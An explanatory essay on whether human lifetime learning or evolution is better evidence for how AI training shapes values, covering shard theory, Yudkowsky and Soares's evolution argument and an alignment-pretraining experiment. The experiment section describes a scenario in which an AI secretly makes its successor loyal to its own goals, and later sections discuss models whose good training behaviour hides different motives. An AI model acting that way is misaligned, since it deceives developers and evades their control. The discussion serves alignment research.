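# Human Learning as Evidence About How AI Systems Learn

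## Brains, evolution and AI training as three learning processes

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it depends on predicting what goals a given training method will produce. No theory can yet do this, so researchers reason from learning processes they understand better. Some use the evolution of species as their guide to AI training. Others think the way a person acquires values over a lifetime is a better guide. A third group thinks brains are evidence only about AI that works like a brain.

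The dispute concerns how differently two copies of the same learner would turn out if they were raised differently, and whether evidence from human lives can answer that question for AI. If it can, it shows how much a developer can achieve by choosing an AI's training data. Evolution is also relevant because it produced the human learner and because, on some accounts, it resembles AI training more than a childhood does.

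### Three processes side by side

| | Evolution | A brain over one life | Gradient descent on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | Connections between neurons | Weights, the numbers that set how strongly units affect each other |
| Signal | Who leaves more offspring | Prediction errors, pleasure, pain, social feeling | A computed error or reward score |
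| How often | Once a generation | All the time | After every batch of examples |
| What is lost at the end | Whatever individuals learned, unless culture keeps it | Whatever the person did not pass on | Nothing, while someone keeps the file |

*Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes* (Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2025) describes evolution as trial and error across generations. Mutation produces variants, some variants leave more offspring, and the next generation carries slightly more of their genes. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Humans pass some of that learning on through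 culture. Even if only one part in ten thousand survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome by Pope's estimate. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes a brain update is worth at least one step of selection, but the gap is so wide that large errors in either would not close it.

The genome is also small beside the brain it builds. *Lost in translation* puts the genome's capacity at about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly that of a compact disc, and the brain's at a conservative 10¹⁴ bits, counting one bit for each synapse (the junction between two neurons). The genome is too small to list all those connections, so it has to hold rules for growing a brain and for changing it afterwards. These rules can still produce a lot of innate behaviour, since a short rule can generate a lot of wiring. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*,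 gives the example of deer mice, whose species dig different kinds of burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind their biological parents dig.

Gradient descent is the standard way of training an artificial neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula, the loss, measures how wrong the output was. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the procedure moves each weight a little that way:

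$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. The finished weights are stored in a file that developers can copy exactly. But developers usually train each new model from scratch, so it does not automatically inherit what an older model learned. It can acquire some of that learning through distillation, in which it trains on the older model's outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher.

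The columns of the table do not correspond exactly. Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a network typically starts from random weights, so gradient descent has to do some of what evolution did for an animal as well as what the animal does by learning. This difference is easy to miss because the two fields use the word "learning" differently. Zador points out that in machine learning it means extracting structure from data and storing it in the network's parameters, while in neuroscience it means a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience.

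Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, proposes a different pairing in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability). Byrnes compares evolution to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, a lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained system. The claim that lifetime learning is the closest match to training needs its own argument.

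### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence about AI values comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make them. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, often with images and audio. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of text from what came before, and its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and some understanding of how people think, so the model learns these too. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" that will continue almost any text in almost any voice.

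Post-training turns the base model into something more like an assistant. Developers may fine-tune it on chosen examples, which is still imitation. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, so the share of reinforcement learning in a model's training matters more than it did a few years ago.

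A brain has no such break between training and use. Someone who works on a hard problem for ten minutes spends the last five using what they learned in the first five. Byrnes observes that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, did not learn in this way, because its weights stayed fixed once training ended. Later models write out long chains of reasoning and can consult notes, so they can build on earlier work within a task. Developers also fine-tune models after release, but a model's weights do not ordinarily change during a conversation.

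### Reward, values and what produces them

A reward function is the rule that determines which events count as good or bad for a learner trained by reinforcement. For a game-playing program, it might be one point for a win and nothing for a loss. In people, it is the innate circuitry behind pleasure, pain and social feeling. A learner's values, which are distinct from its reward function, are what it steers towards across many situations. A child whose parents praise her piano practice may, years later, play every evening when she is alone in the house. The praise was a reward that helped to form her love of music, a value that now persists without the praise.

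Pope made the same distinction for neural networks in an interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast. He said that GPT-4's training minimised prediction error, but that minimising prediction error is not GPT-4's goal, "unless you prompt it in some really weird way." The distinction is a claim about what usually happens, so it does not rule out a learner that comes to want reward for its own sake.

Put together, these terms give a schema for the whole comparison:

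**learning algorithm + reward function + training environment → values**

The learning algorithm is the fixed procedure that changes the learner. The training environment is everything the learner experiences while it is changing: data, tasks, their order, feedback and interactions with others. Pretraining has no reward in the strict sense, so the loss takes the place of the reward function. The plus signs are only approximate, because the parts interact. For example, a shy child and a bold child at the same school spend time with different people.

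The schema turns the question about two copies into an experiment that holds the algorithm and the loss fixed and varies the environment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems acting badly in one case and well in the other. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

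| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Only the good examples affected behaviour in scenarios that no synthetic document covered. All four models then went through identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

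So the pretraining data made a large difference, though not always in the expected direction. The study used a questionnaire to measure what a small model predicts an AI assistant would choose. A capable system doing real work with real tools may act differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the study among evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects a system's propensities.

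Inner alignment means that what a trained system pursues matches the criterion it was trained on. Training can fail to produce this match. Suppose a program earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit is in the top right corner. The program may learn to seek exits or to seek top right corners. Either goal earns full reward in training, but the program is inner aligned only if it learns to seek exits.

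Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learner trained on and those it later meets. Leong and colleagues describe a model that learned to recognise tumours in images from certain demographic groups and then does poorly on patients from others. Moving the exit in the maze would also be a distribution shift, and would show which goal the maze program had learned.

Pope warns against confusing this kind of shift with a second upbringing. In a true shift, one trained system receives new inputs. A person born today and a person born 50,000 years ago are the products of two separate training runs in different environments, so the differences between them are evidence about upbringing.

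### When one system is evidence about another

An argument from brains to AI is an argument by analogy: the source (brains) resembles the target (AI) in known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why counting resemblances is not an adequate test of such arguments. Being the same colour, for swans, and being the same length, for line segments, are relations with identical logical properties, but nobody concludes that line segments of the same length gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

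The same caution applies to more serious mathematics. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* derives a single law for natural selection and algorithmic learning. One step of evolution, $\Delta\theta = P\alpha$, multiplies the force of selection $\alpha$ by a matrix $P$ that describes how traits vary together. Newton's method for reducing an error $U$ has the same form, $\Delta\theta = -H^{-1}\nabla U$, with the slope $\nabla U$ as the force and the inverse of the curvature $H$ as the matrix. This real similarity might support a conclusion about how fast each process makes improvements, but it doesn't support one about values, because the equations describe how a quantity changes and contain no term for what the resulting organism or AI system wants.

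Mary Hesse's 1966 account of analogy, which Bartha takes as a starting point, separates horizontal relations, which are likenesses between two systems (neurons resemble the units of a network), from vertical relations, which hold within each system (praise led a child to love music). Hesse required observable likenesses, causal vertical relations, and no known essential difference between the systems. Bartha finds all three requirements too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without observable likenesses. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin correctly guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no causal link. And which differences are essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

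Bartha's test for an analogy has two parts. The shared features must be clearly connected in the source to the feature one wants to carry over ("prior association"), and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target ("potential for generalization"). To argue from human learning to AI, someone must first show how a person's reward circuitry and experience produce that person's values, and then show that nothing in the AI would stop the same connection from holding. Reiss (2017) counts only differences in features responsible for the causal relation. For example, differences in digestion matter when one asks whether a substance that poisons one species will poison another. By that standard, silicon is an objection to the human comparison only if it changes how the system learns, while the lack of a sense of shame might be a serious objection.

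Biologists face the problem daily, because they test on animals what they can't test on people. The philosopher Daniel Steel studied their reasoning in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Sean Trott reviews with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel's main case is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers had to work out which animal to use as a model for humans. They compared how the three species metabolise the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. The processed poison then bound to DNA in the rats' liver cells, and those cells had unusually many mutations of one particular kind. The same kind of mutation also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Together these findings made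 the rat a better model for humans than the mouse.

Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. It involves comparing the two mechanisms at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. Late stages are especially useful to compare because earlier differences tend to show up there.

Steel calls one remaining difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that the model resembles the target in the ways that matter, we seem to need to know already how the target works, which would make studying the model unnecessary. Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. For example, researchers could see that humans lack the mouse's defence without knowing every step in how cancer develops in humans.

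The circle affects AI systems unevenly. Researchers can train several copies of a small model and compare them directly, as Tice and colleagues did using about 20,000 chip-hours per model, so the human comparison adds little. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so developers are unlikely to train four versions for a comparison, and systems that don't exist yet can't be tested at all. In these cases, the developer has an advantage over the toxicologist, because people choose the learning algorithm, the reward function and much of the training environment, and so know them before training begins. But these are all early stages in the chain, and a match there is weaker evidence than a match at a later stage, because a difference that nobody thought to list can still arise between the training and the values.

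## The case for human lifetime learning as the closest comparison

Pope developed much of the case for the human comparison with Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. They start by observing that some people care about dogs, some about strangers and some about diamonds. Something in their brains and lives made them care, so some process produces this kind of caring, and researchers can study it. Most proposed ways of giving an AI good values lack this evidence, because nobody has seen them work.

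The diamonds come from an exercise in alignment theory, which asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, using unlimited computing power if needed. The exercise is hard even though chemists can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The program has to pursue actual diamonds, not just sensor readings that report them, and it has to keep doing so even if it learns new physics and stops representing the world in terms of atoms. In July 2022 Turner and Pope complained that researchers went straight from this exercise to idealised mathematical agents, even though human minds already cared about diamonds. Some readers replied that people mostly want diamonds for status, and that marketing taught them to. That seems right, but the argument works equally well with people who care about a dog or a friend.

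Turner also made the argument through a story in which "protein computers" stand for humans. An alien visits and mentions that its species solved AI alignment a while ago by building these computers and training them with something like reinforcement learning, using crude reward signals such as a circuit that fires when the sensors detect a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for smarter machines, but it leaves a few billion of the computers for anyone to study. Turner thinks that finding out how the aliens did it should then be the top priority for many alignment researchers.

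The argument guarantees only that a mechanism exists. People may not be able to understand it, and it may not work without human reward circuits. One reader compared the argument to announcing that nuclear forces are an untapped source of energy, which is true but doesn't help anyone build a reactor. Turner accepted that human brains might be too hard to understand for now, in which case he wanted to come back to them after each major advance in machine learning.

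### Mechanism before resemblance

Turner and Pope want to know the mechanism by which people usually turn out fairly kind. They don't argue that AI systems probably will too because people do. "People are kind because evolution selected for kindness" isn't enough for them, because it doesn't explain how kindness works in a brain. Turner would prefer an explanation that identifies the reward circuits involved, the childhood experiences that activated them, and the thoughts that they strengthened. It would also cover why the child already had a concept of other people by then, though Turner could give only parts of this explanation.

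Pope holds the other side to the same standard. Replying to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he defended his example of Evo-Inc, an imaginary carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Evo-Inc's disasters are not evidence about other carmakers, however similar the companies look, because the causes are different. This reasoning is close to Bartha's test for analogies, and it also applies to the comparison with human learning.

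Understanding the mechanism would also let developers copy it. In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope compared the task to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures everything the camera measures more exactly than a human copyist could. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, only a painted copy would preserve any of it. Because nobody can list everything that matters about human values, Pope wants AI systems to acquire values by the process that produced ours, in the hope that they will also acquire the parts nobody thought to list.

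This is a good reason to copy a process one doesn't fully understand, but only if the copy includes the parts that matter. The other camps dispute whether reinforcement learning on a neural network is the same process as learning in childhood or only resembles it in outline.

Another objection is that people treat each other decently partly because they are rough equals. The strong may fall ill, and liars may get caught. Someone who had held absolute power since birth might treat others very badly, and a very capable AI could be in that position. Defenders of the human comparison answer that parents have enormous power over small children and mostly love them, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals that can do nothing in return. Pope adds that the aerodynamics of bird flight also hold for aircraft that can lift a ton, which no bird can do. He thinks nobody can tell whether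 human kindness would survive a large increase in power without knowing how that kindness works.

That reply supports neither side, because not knowing the mechanism is also no reason to expect kindness to survive. The example of parents is also less reassuring than it looks, because parental love probably draws on innate circuits that an AI would lack unless someone built an equivalent.

### How far selection goes

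One reason for Pope's optimism is that some people care about others far more than the average person does. Picking the best of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection, where each bit halves the pool ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$). Pope argues that people would differ very little in how caring they are if the process that makes them caring had no room for improvement.

Suppose for illustration that caring follows a normal distribution. A person at the 1-in-1,000 level, which takes about 10 bits of selection, is then about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. A person at the 1-in-a-billion level, which takes about 30 bits, is only about 6 standard deviations above it. Selecting from people who already exist therefore gives diminishing returns, because the distance from the average grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits. Also, anyone who picks the kindest-seeming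 person out of 1,000 is partly selecting for the appearance of kindness.

Pope proposes understanding the process and then adjusting it, which could produce results outside the existing range. Animal breeders get such results by selecting again in every generation from new variation. So the calculation doesn't refute Pope. But people vary a lot in height and nobody has grown to five metres, so we can't infer from the spread among people how far the adjustment could go.

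### Screening off evolution

Later in 2022 Pope argued directly that human learning is better evidence than evolution about what an AI will value. The argument begins with a claim about causes. Evolution did not act on anyone's values directly. It shaped a learning algorithm and some reward circuits, and these produce values as a person lives in some environment. So someone who knew all of those things about a person would learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of the species. Statisticians would say that they screen off evolution, which can be written as a conditional independence:

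$$P(V \mid A, R, E, G) = P(V \mid A, R, E)$$

Here $V$ is the person's values, $A$ the learning algorithm (including the brain's wiring at birth), $R$ the reward circuits, $E$ the training environment and $G$ the evolutionary history.

The equation is almost certainly true, but it shows less than it seems to. It holds for any cause that works only through intermediate steps. For example, the code, reward function and data screen off an AI developer's intentions in the same way. The equation also assumes that we know $A$ and $R$. For people we know only fragments of them, so evolutionary history is still evidence about the rest.

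An experiment that Pope described to Filan shows that an animal's lifetime rewards can fail to predict its behavior. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, even though all their experiences with it had been bad. Someone who knew that salt shortage can kill animals might have predicted this, but someone who knew only the rats' lifetime rewards would have expected them to stay away.

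Pope's explanation, like Byrnes's, is that the genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt. During the rat's life, this predictor becomes linked to whatever the rat has learned about where salt is. A hardwired rule then makes the things linked to salt attractive when the body is short of it. Once we add the rule to $R$, evolution is screened off again, but thinking about survival gave us a reason to look for the rule.

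### Five reasons to prefer the human comparison

Screening off explains why the two comparisons are separate sources of evidence. Pope then gives five reasons to put far more weight on human learning.

**AI training resembles human learning more closely than it resembles evolution.** Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking, just as experience changes the brain, whereas evolution changes only the genes that shape the brain. In a follow-up, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope points out that nobody trains AI with a two-level process like evolution's, in which each step of selection contains a whole lifetime of learning.

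This is the strongest of the five, because how directly a process works affects how precisely it can shape values. Evolution is still the closer comparison for the outer loop, in which developers train a model, dislike something about it, change the reward function or the data, and train another. Byrnes similarly pairs evolution with the engineers. But unlike natural selection, developers can examine a model and change its training on purpose.

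Pope also notes that the genome is small compared with both a brain and a modern network. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained hold about eighteen times as many bits as the genome, if each parameter takes 16 bits. Size clearly affects how well a network learns, but it is much less clear that it affects which values the network ends up with, so this similarity between brains and networks should count for less.

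**There are billions of people, and the human species evolved only once.** Each person has a slightly different brain, slightly different reward circuits and a different life, and Pope counts each as a data point. But these data points are far from independent, because all of them share most of one design. For $n$ equally correlated observations, the number of independent observations that would be as informative about the overall average is

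$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between any two of them. Here it means how alike two people's outcomes are, compared with the full range of outcomes among possible learners. Nobody knows its value, so the following figures are only an illustration.

| People observed | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
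| 8 billion | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent learners can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the share of variation among possible learners that comes from their basic design. If that share is half, all the people alive count as about two independent learners, so billions of humans are a poor sample of learners in general.

The human population is a much better sample for estimating how changing the environment changes human values than for estimating the average over all possible learners. Suppose we compare the average outcomes of two groups of $m$ people with different upbringings. Their shared design affects both groups equally, so it cancels, and the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)/m$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of outcomes among possible learners and $r$ is the correlation between two people's outcomes. With $r = 0.5$ and 1,000 people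 in each group, the standard error is about 3% of $\sigma$. For the average over all possible learners, it stays above 70% of $\sigma$ no matter how many people we observe. (The calculation for the two groups assumes that chance decided who got which upbringing, but real parents pass on genes as well as a home.) So Pope's billions of people can provide a lot of evidence about how upbringing affects humans, but rather little about whether a differently built learner would respond in the same way.

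Pope concedes that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible learners, but argues that human evolution, as a single process, occupies an even smaller one. He told Filan that some unusual people are evidence that human values survive big changes to the learner. Blind people receive very different training data from sighted people, and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness, yet blind people's morals are much the same. People who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since soon after birth also behave, on Pope's account, much like everyone else.

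These cases are good evidence that human values don't depend on any one sense or on an intact brain. But blind children still grow up among people who talk to them and look after them, and their pain, pleasure and social feeling presumably work much as other people's do. The cases vary sensory input and brain structure but keep the reward circuits and social contact, which are what an AI is most likely to lack.

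Evidence about human learning is easier to get than evidence about human evolution. Our ancestors' environment is gone, and researchers still disagree about which pressures made humans so intelligent. Psychologists can watch people learn today and sometimes intervene, though they can't assign children to cruel homes or run one childhood twice. But if ease of access is a reason to prefer evidence from human learning over evidence from evolution, it is also a reason to prefer experiments on small networks over both.

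**Evolution could not have succeeded.** People who use evolution as a warning point out that it selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and its relatives', yet hardly anyone has this as a goal. Pope replies that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it. Selection can act only on differences within a population, and nobody differed in how much they valued fitness. In the selection equation of the previous section, $\Delta\theta = P\alpha$, a trait that doesn't vary contributes nothing to $P$, so no force $\alpha$ can change it, however strong. To make people care about their genetic fitness, evolution would have had to build an innate model of DNA into them. Food and pain are much easier targets because they relate directly to sensory input.

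Pope's reply weakens the warning considerably. If evolution was bound to fail, its failure was equally likely whether instilling a chosen goal is generally hard or generally easy:

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{generally hard})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{generally easy})} \approx 1$$

An observation with a likelihood ratio near 1 should not change anyone's mind. The reply also shows that developers can control whether the learner has a concept before reward begins. Pretraining gives a language model concepts of honesty and harm before post-training rewards anything. A network that learned by reinforcement from random weights would start without those concepts, more like our ancestors. Defenders of the evolution comparison point out that people today do have the concept of genetic fitness and still mostly prefer ice cream to pursuing it.

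### How much weight Pope gave each source

Pope roughly estimated that 60% of his evidence on how training shapes values came from human learning, 4% from evolution and 36% from other sources, including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and current machine-learning results. He said he had not considered the estimate very deeply. In a later edit, he said he had since learned more about deep learning theory and had shifted his weights "quite a lot" towards machine-learning results, but he gave no new figures.

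The revision makes sense, because direct evidence about networks was scarcer in 2022 than it is now. It also means the 60% is not Pope's settled view. The main point of the estimate was the 15-to-1 ratio between human learning and evolution, and the five reasons support a large ratio better than they support any particular share for human learning.

Pope draws a fairly hopeful conclusion from human lives, that people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and giving that person great power over the future probably wouldn't change this. He doesn't claim that people are inner aligned with their reward circuits, since most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved.

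The dog lover is a plausible case, but people also change their account of what they value as their powers grow. Before contraception, wanting sex usually led to having children. With contraception, many people chose sex without children, and they now regard that as what they valued all along. People surveyed before contraception might have answered differently. If a modest increase in power can separate values that once went together, the dog lover's values might separate too, in ways that neither we nor the dog lover would predict.

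### Shard theory

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of how reward produces values. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes it as a research programme on how a learner's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it acquires. The theory is meant to cover both people and AI models. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, and a person's values are a large collection of shards.

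The standard example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Sugar on the baby's tongue sets off an innate reward circuit, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before (credit assignment). At first this produces little more than a reflex to grab a pouch within reach. Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what it will see and hear, which gives it a concept of the pouch as a thing that still exists when out of sight. Reward can then strengthen thoughts that use this concept, such as the thought of turning round to where the pouch was. Later the child can plan to fetch juice from another room. By this stage the juice shard steers the child towards juice in many situations, including ones in which the child has never had a reward.

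Under shard theory, social values grow in the same way, and Pope calls reward "the chisel that shapes those values". *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this builds a lasting influence in favour of friendship.

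On this account, the genome shapes people's values mostly through simple reward circuits, because it can't refer directly to what a person will learn. The concept of death or of a friend forms at a slightly different place in each brain, so no gene can specify "fear the thing at this location". Pope expects about half of the differences between people's values to be genetic, and much of that half to come from differences in reward circuits, such as how strongly they respond to sugar. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller reads this as a blank-slate view, which Pope denies.

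In the theory, shards that are active at the same time bid for plans. Neuroscientists describe something similar in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its brain each handle one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and each sends a signal to the striatum. The rest of the circuit suppresses every behaviour until the striatum selects the strongest signal. This resemblance makes the bidding picture more plausible, though lampreys have much less to decide than humans do.

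Shard theory explains some familiar inconsistencies well, such as a dieter hiding the biscuits. Someone with one fixed ranking of biscuits and fitness would have no reason to do this, since they could choose whichever they preferred. But if seeing a biscuit activates one influence and planning the week activates another, it makes sense for the dieter, while planning, to put the biscuits out of sight.

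### Where the account is incomplete

Conditioning, in which reward strengthens behaviour, is only one of many kinds of learning that psychologists recognise. People also learn by remembering facts and events, and by copying others from infancy. Most of the ideas behind an adult's long-term plans probably come from what other people said and did. For example, someone can save for retirement without ever having been poor or old.

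Shard theory describes one part of how attention works but leaves out another. In an experiment published in 2016, Anderson and colleagues had people search for coloured circles, some in colours that had previously earned them money. Those colours drew people's attention, more strongly in people whose brains released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. This is the kind of context-triggered influence shard theory describes. But people can also direct their attention on purpose, as when a bored student goes back to listening to a lecture. Corbetta and Shulman proposed in 2002 that a separate brain network handles this. A theory of values needs to explain where this deliberate control comes from, since it lets people connect their scattered impulses and sometimes override them.

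Pope answers that reward can also act on thoughts. For example, a person may have learned to find rude thoughts unpleasant, and so steer away from them without doing anything visible. This could allow the theory to explain deliberate control, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because an observer can't see the supposed rewards.

Pope told Filan that most of the theory's successes are explanations of things already known. But the theory does rule some things out. For example, it implies that people won't be generally anxious around tall sunflowers, because nobody has an innate reward circuit concerned with them, and people aren't. Pope also forecast that useful AI systems won't pursue the same objective in every context. Developers once trained a language model too hard to sound positive, and it turned every conversation towards a wedding party. When it couldn't, it ended the document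 and began a new one about a wedding. Pope said such single-mindedness is possible but makes a model useless.

Shard theory doesn't clearly predict what happens to a collection of shards as the learner becomes more capable. Filan suggested that they might learn to cooperate so well that the whole system pursues one consistent objective. Pope once thought so too, but now thinks this would take too much computation, since the shards would have to predict every future context and how much each of them should count in it. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* raises the possibility that one shard, better at planning than the rest, takes control. It also notes that Lawrence Chan's summary of the theory lists this outcome among the theory's own claims. It concludes that shard theory is incomplete rather than wrong, and that people's uses of it so far have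 probably led to more mistakes than progress. The lack of a clear prediction is a serious gap when the theory is applied to a very capable AI, because a mixture of contextual values would behave very differently from a single planner with one dominant value.

Dogs are a problem for the claim that values depend heavily on experience and only slightly on how the learner is built. A dog has most of the same brain parts as a person and may spend its whole life in a human family, but it ends up with a dog's values. Shard theory can explain this by dogs' different reward circuits and fewer concepts. But if so, an AI whose reward is a passed test or a preference score might end up at least as different from us as a dog is. However, a language model has one big advantage over a dog, because it learns from an enormous record of what people think and care about.

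Filan asked Pope why, given all this, he wasn't trying to give AI systems something like a childhood. Pope answered that pretraining followed by some reinforcement learning is already close to what the brain does, and that experiments at anything like the brain's scale cost too much. He also thinks some features of the brain would be dangerous to copy. A person can change their morality by sitting quietly and thinking about moral philosophy, and nobody watching would know. GPT-4's weights changed only when its developers trained it on inputs and outputs they could read, and Pope wanted to keep it that way.

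## The case for evolution as a comparison, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put much more weight on evolution than Pope does. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Much of the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on the comparison with evolution.

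### One criterion, many wants

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet hardly anyone sets out to leave as many copies as possible. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines people who do. They have sex only to reproduce, so they never use birth control. They eat because they have worked out that they need food to reproduce, and they give up sweets once sweets start to harm them. Real people want sex, sweetness and company for their own sake, because people who wanted these things used to leave more descendants.

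Developers also select models by their results. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares put online with the book, describes both natural selection and gradient descent as blindly adjusting inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. Many different motives can produce the same good behaviour, so a developer can't tell from a high score which motive the model has.

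The difference between motives can also stay hidden for a long time. In Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist points out that our ancestors would have looked like good gene-spreaders to an observer, since parents who loved their children did spread their genes. That link has weakened now that parents can help their children in many ways that don't lead to more descendants. It would break if people could upload their minds to computers and leave DNA behind. So an AI's good behaviour in training may be weak evidence of what it will do when it has many more options.

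In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson summarises the book as claiming that knowing a mind was produced by selection or training does little to help us predict what it will want in new circumstances. Davis's optimist disagrees, arguing that aliens who studied our ancestors carefully could have predicted that a technological society would care about sex, sugar and fun. That seems right, but the aliens would have had to study human drives. If they had known only the selection criterion, they would have predicted a society devoted to copying genes. AI developers are closer to the position of aliens who know only the criterion, because they know their training criterion exactly but their models' drives rather poorly.

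### A lever without its machinery

Yudkowsky argued against the comparison with childhood in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), long before large language models existed. The title comes from an old science-fiction show in which aliens dematerialise their ships to fly through asteroids. The heroes capture one of the ships, take a lever from its bridge and fit it to their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls.

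Yudkowsky thinks people who propose to raise an AI with kind but firm parents overlook the brain machinery that lets a child respond to an upbringing. They notice the effects of upbringing because upbringings vary, but miss the machinery because nearly every child has it. Similarly, an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs genes for the coat, for sensing cold and for connecting the two. It is therefore more complex than an animal that always has a thick coat, though an observer might attribute the coat entirely to the cold. A child who answers kindness with kindness also needs innate machinery for doing so, and a fish lacks the machinery to learn from a religious upbringing. The machinery can even add things that the environment lacks. For example, children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without proper grammar develop a creole that has proper grammar.

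Yudkowsky adds that if the programmers did know how to build this machinery, they could more easily build an AI that is kind no matter how people treat it.

The warning still applies to anyone who assumes that kind treatment will make an AI kind. But the essay assumes that programmers would have to write the machinery line by line, and language models are instead trained by gradient descent, which can build responses that no programmer wrote. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on examples of well-behaved AI made far fewer misaligned choices, so they clearly had machinery that responded to such examples. However, they were learning to predict text about good behaviour, not being treated well. The result therefore supports choosing an AI's training text carefully more than it supports raising it lovingly.

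A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* recalls Yudkowsky claiming that evolution spent many generations making the path from reward to values predictable, at least for things like food and other people. The commenter asks why evolution would have needed to do this. If reinforcement learning ordinarily leads a learner to care about the things around it when reward arrives, an AI may not need special tuning to learn human values. Otherwise, human learning is much weaker evidence about AI.

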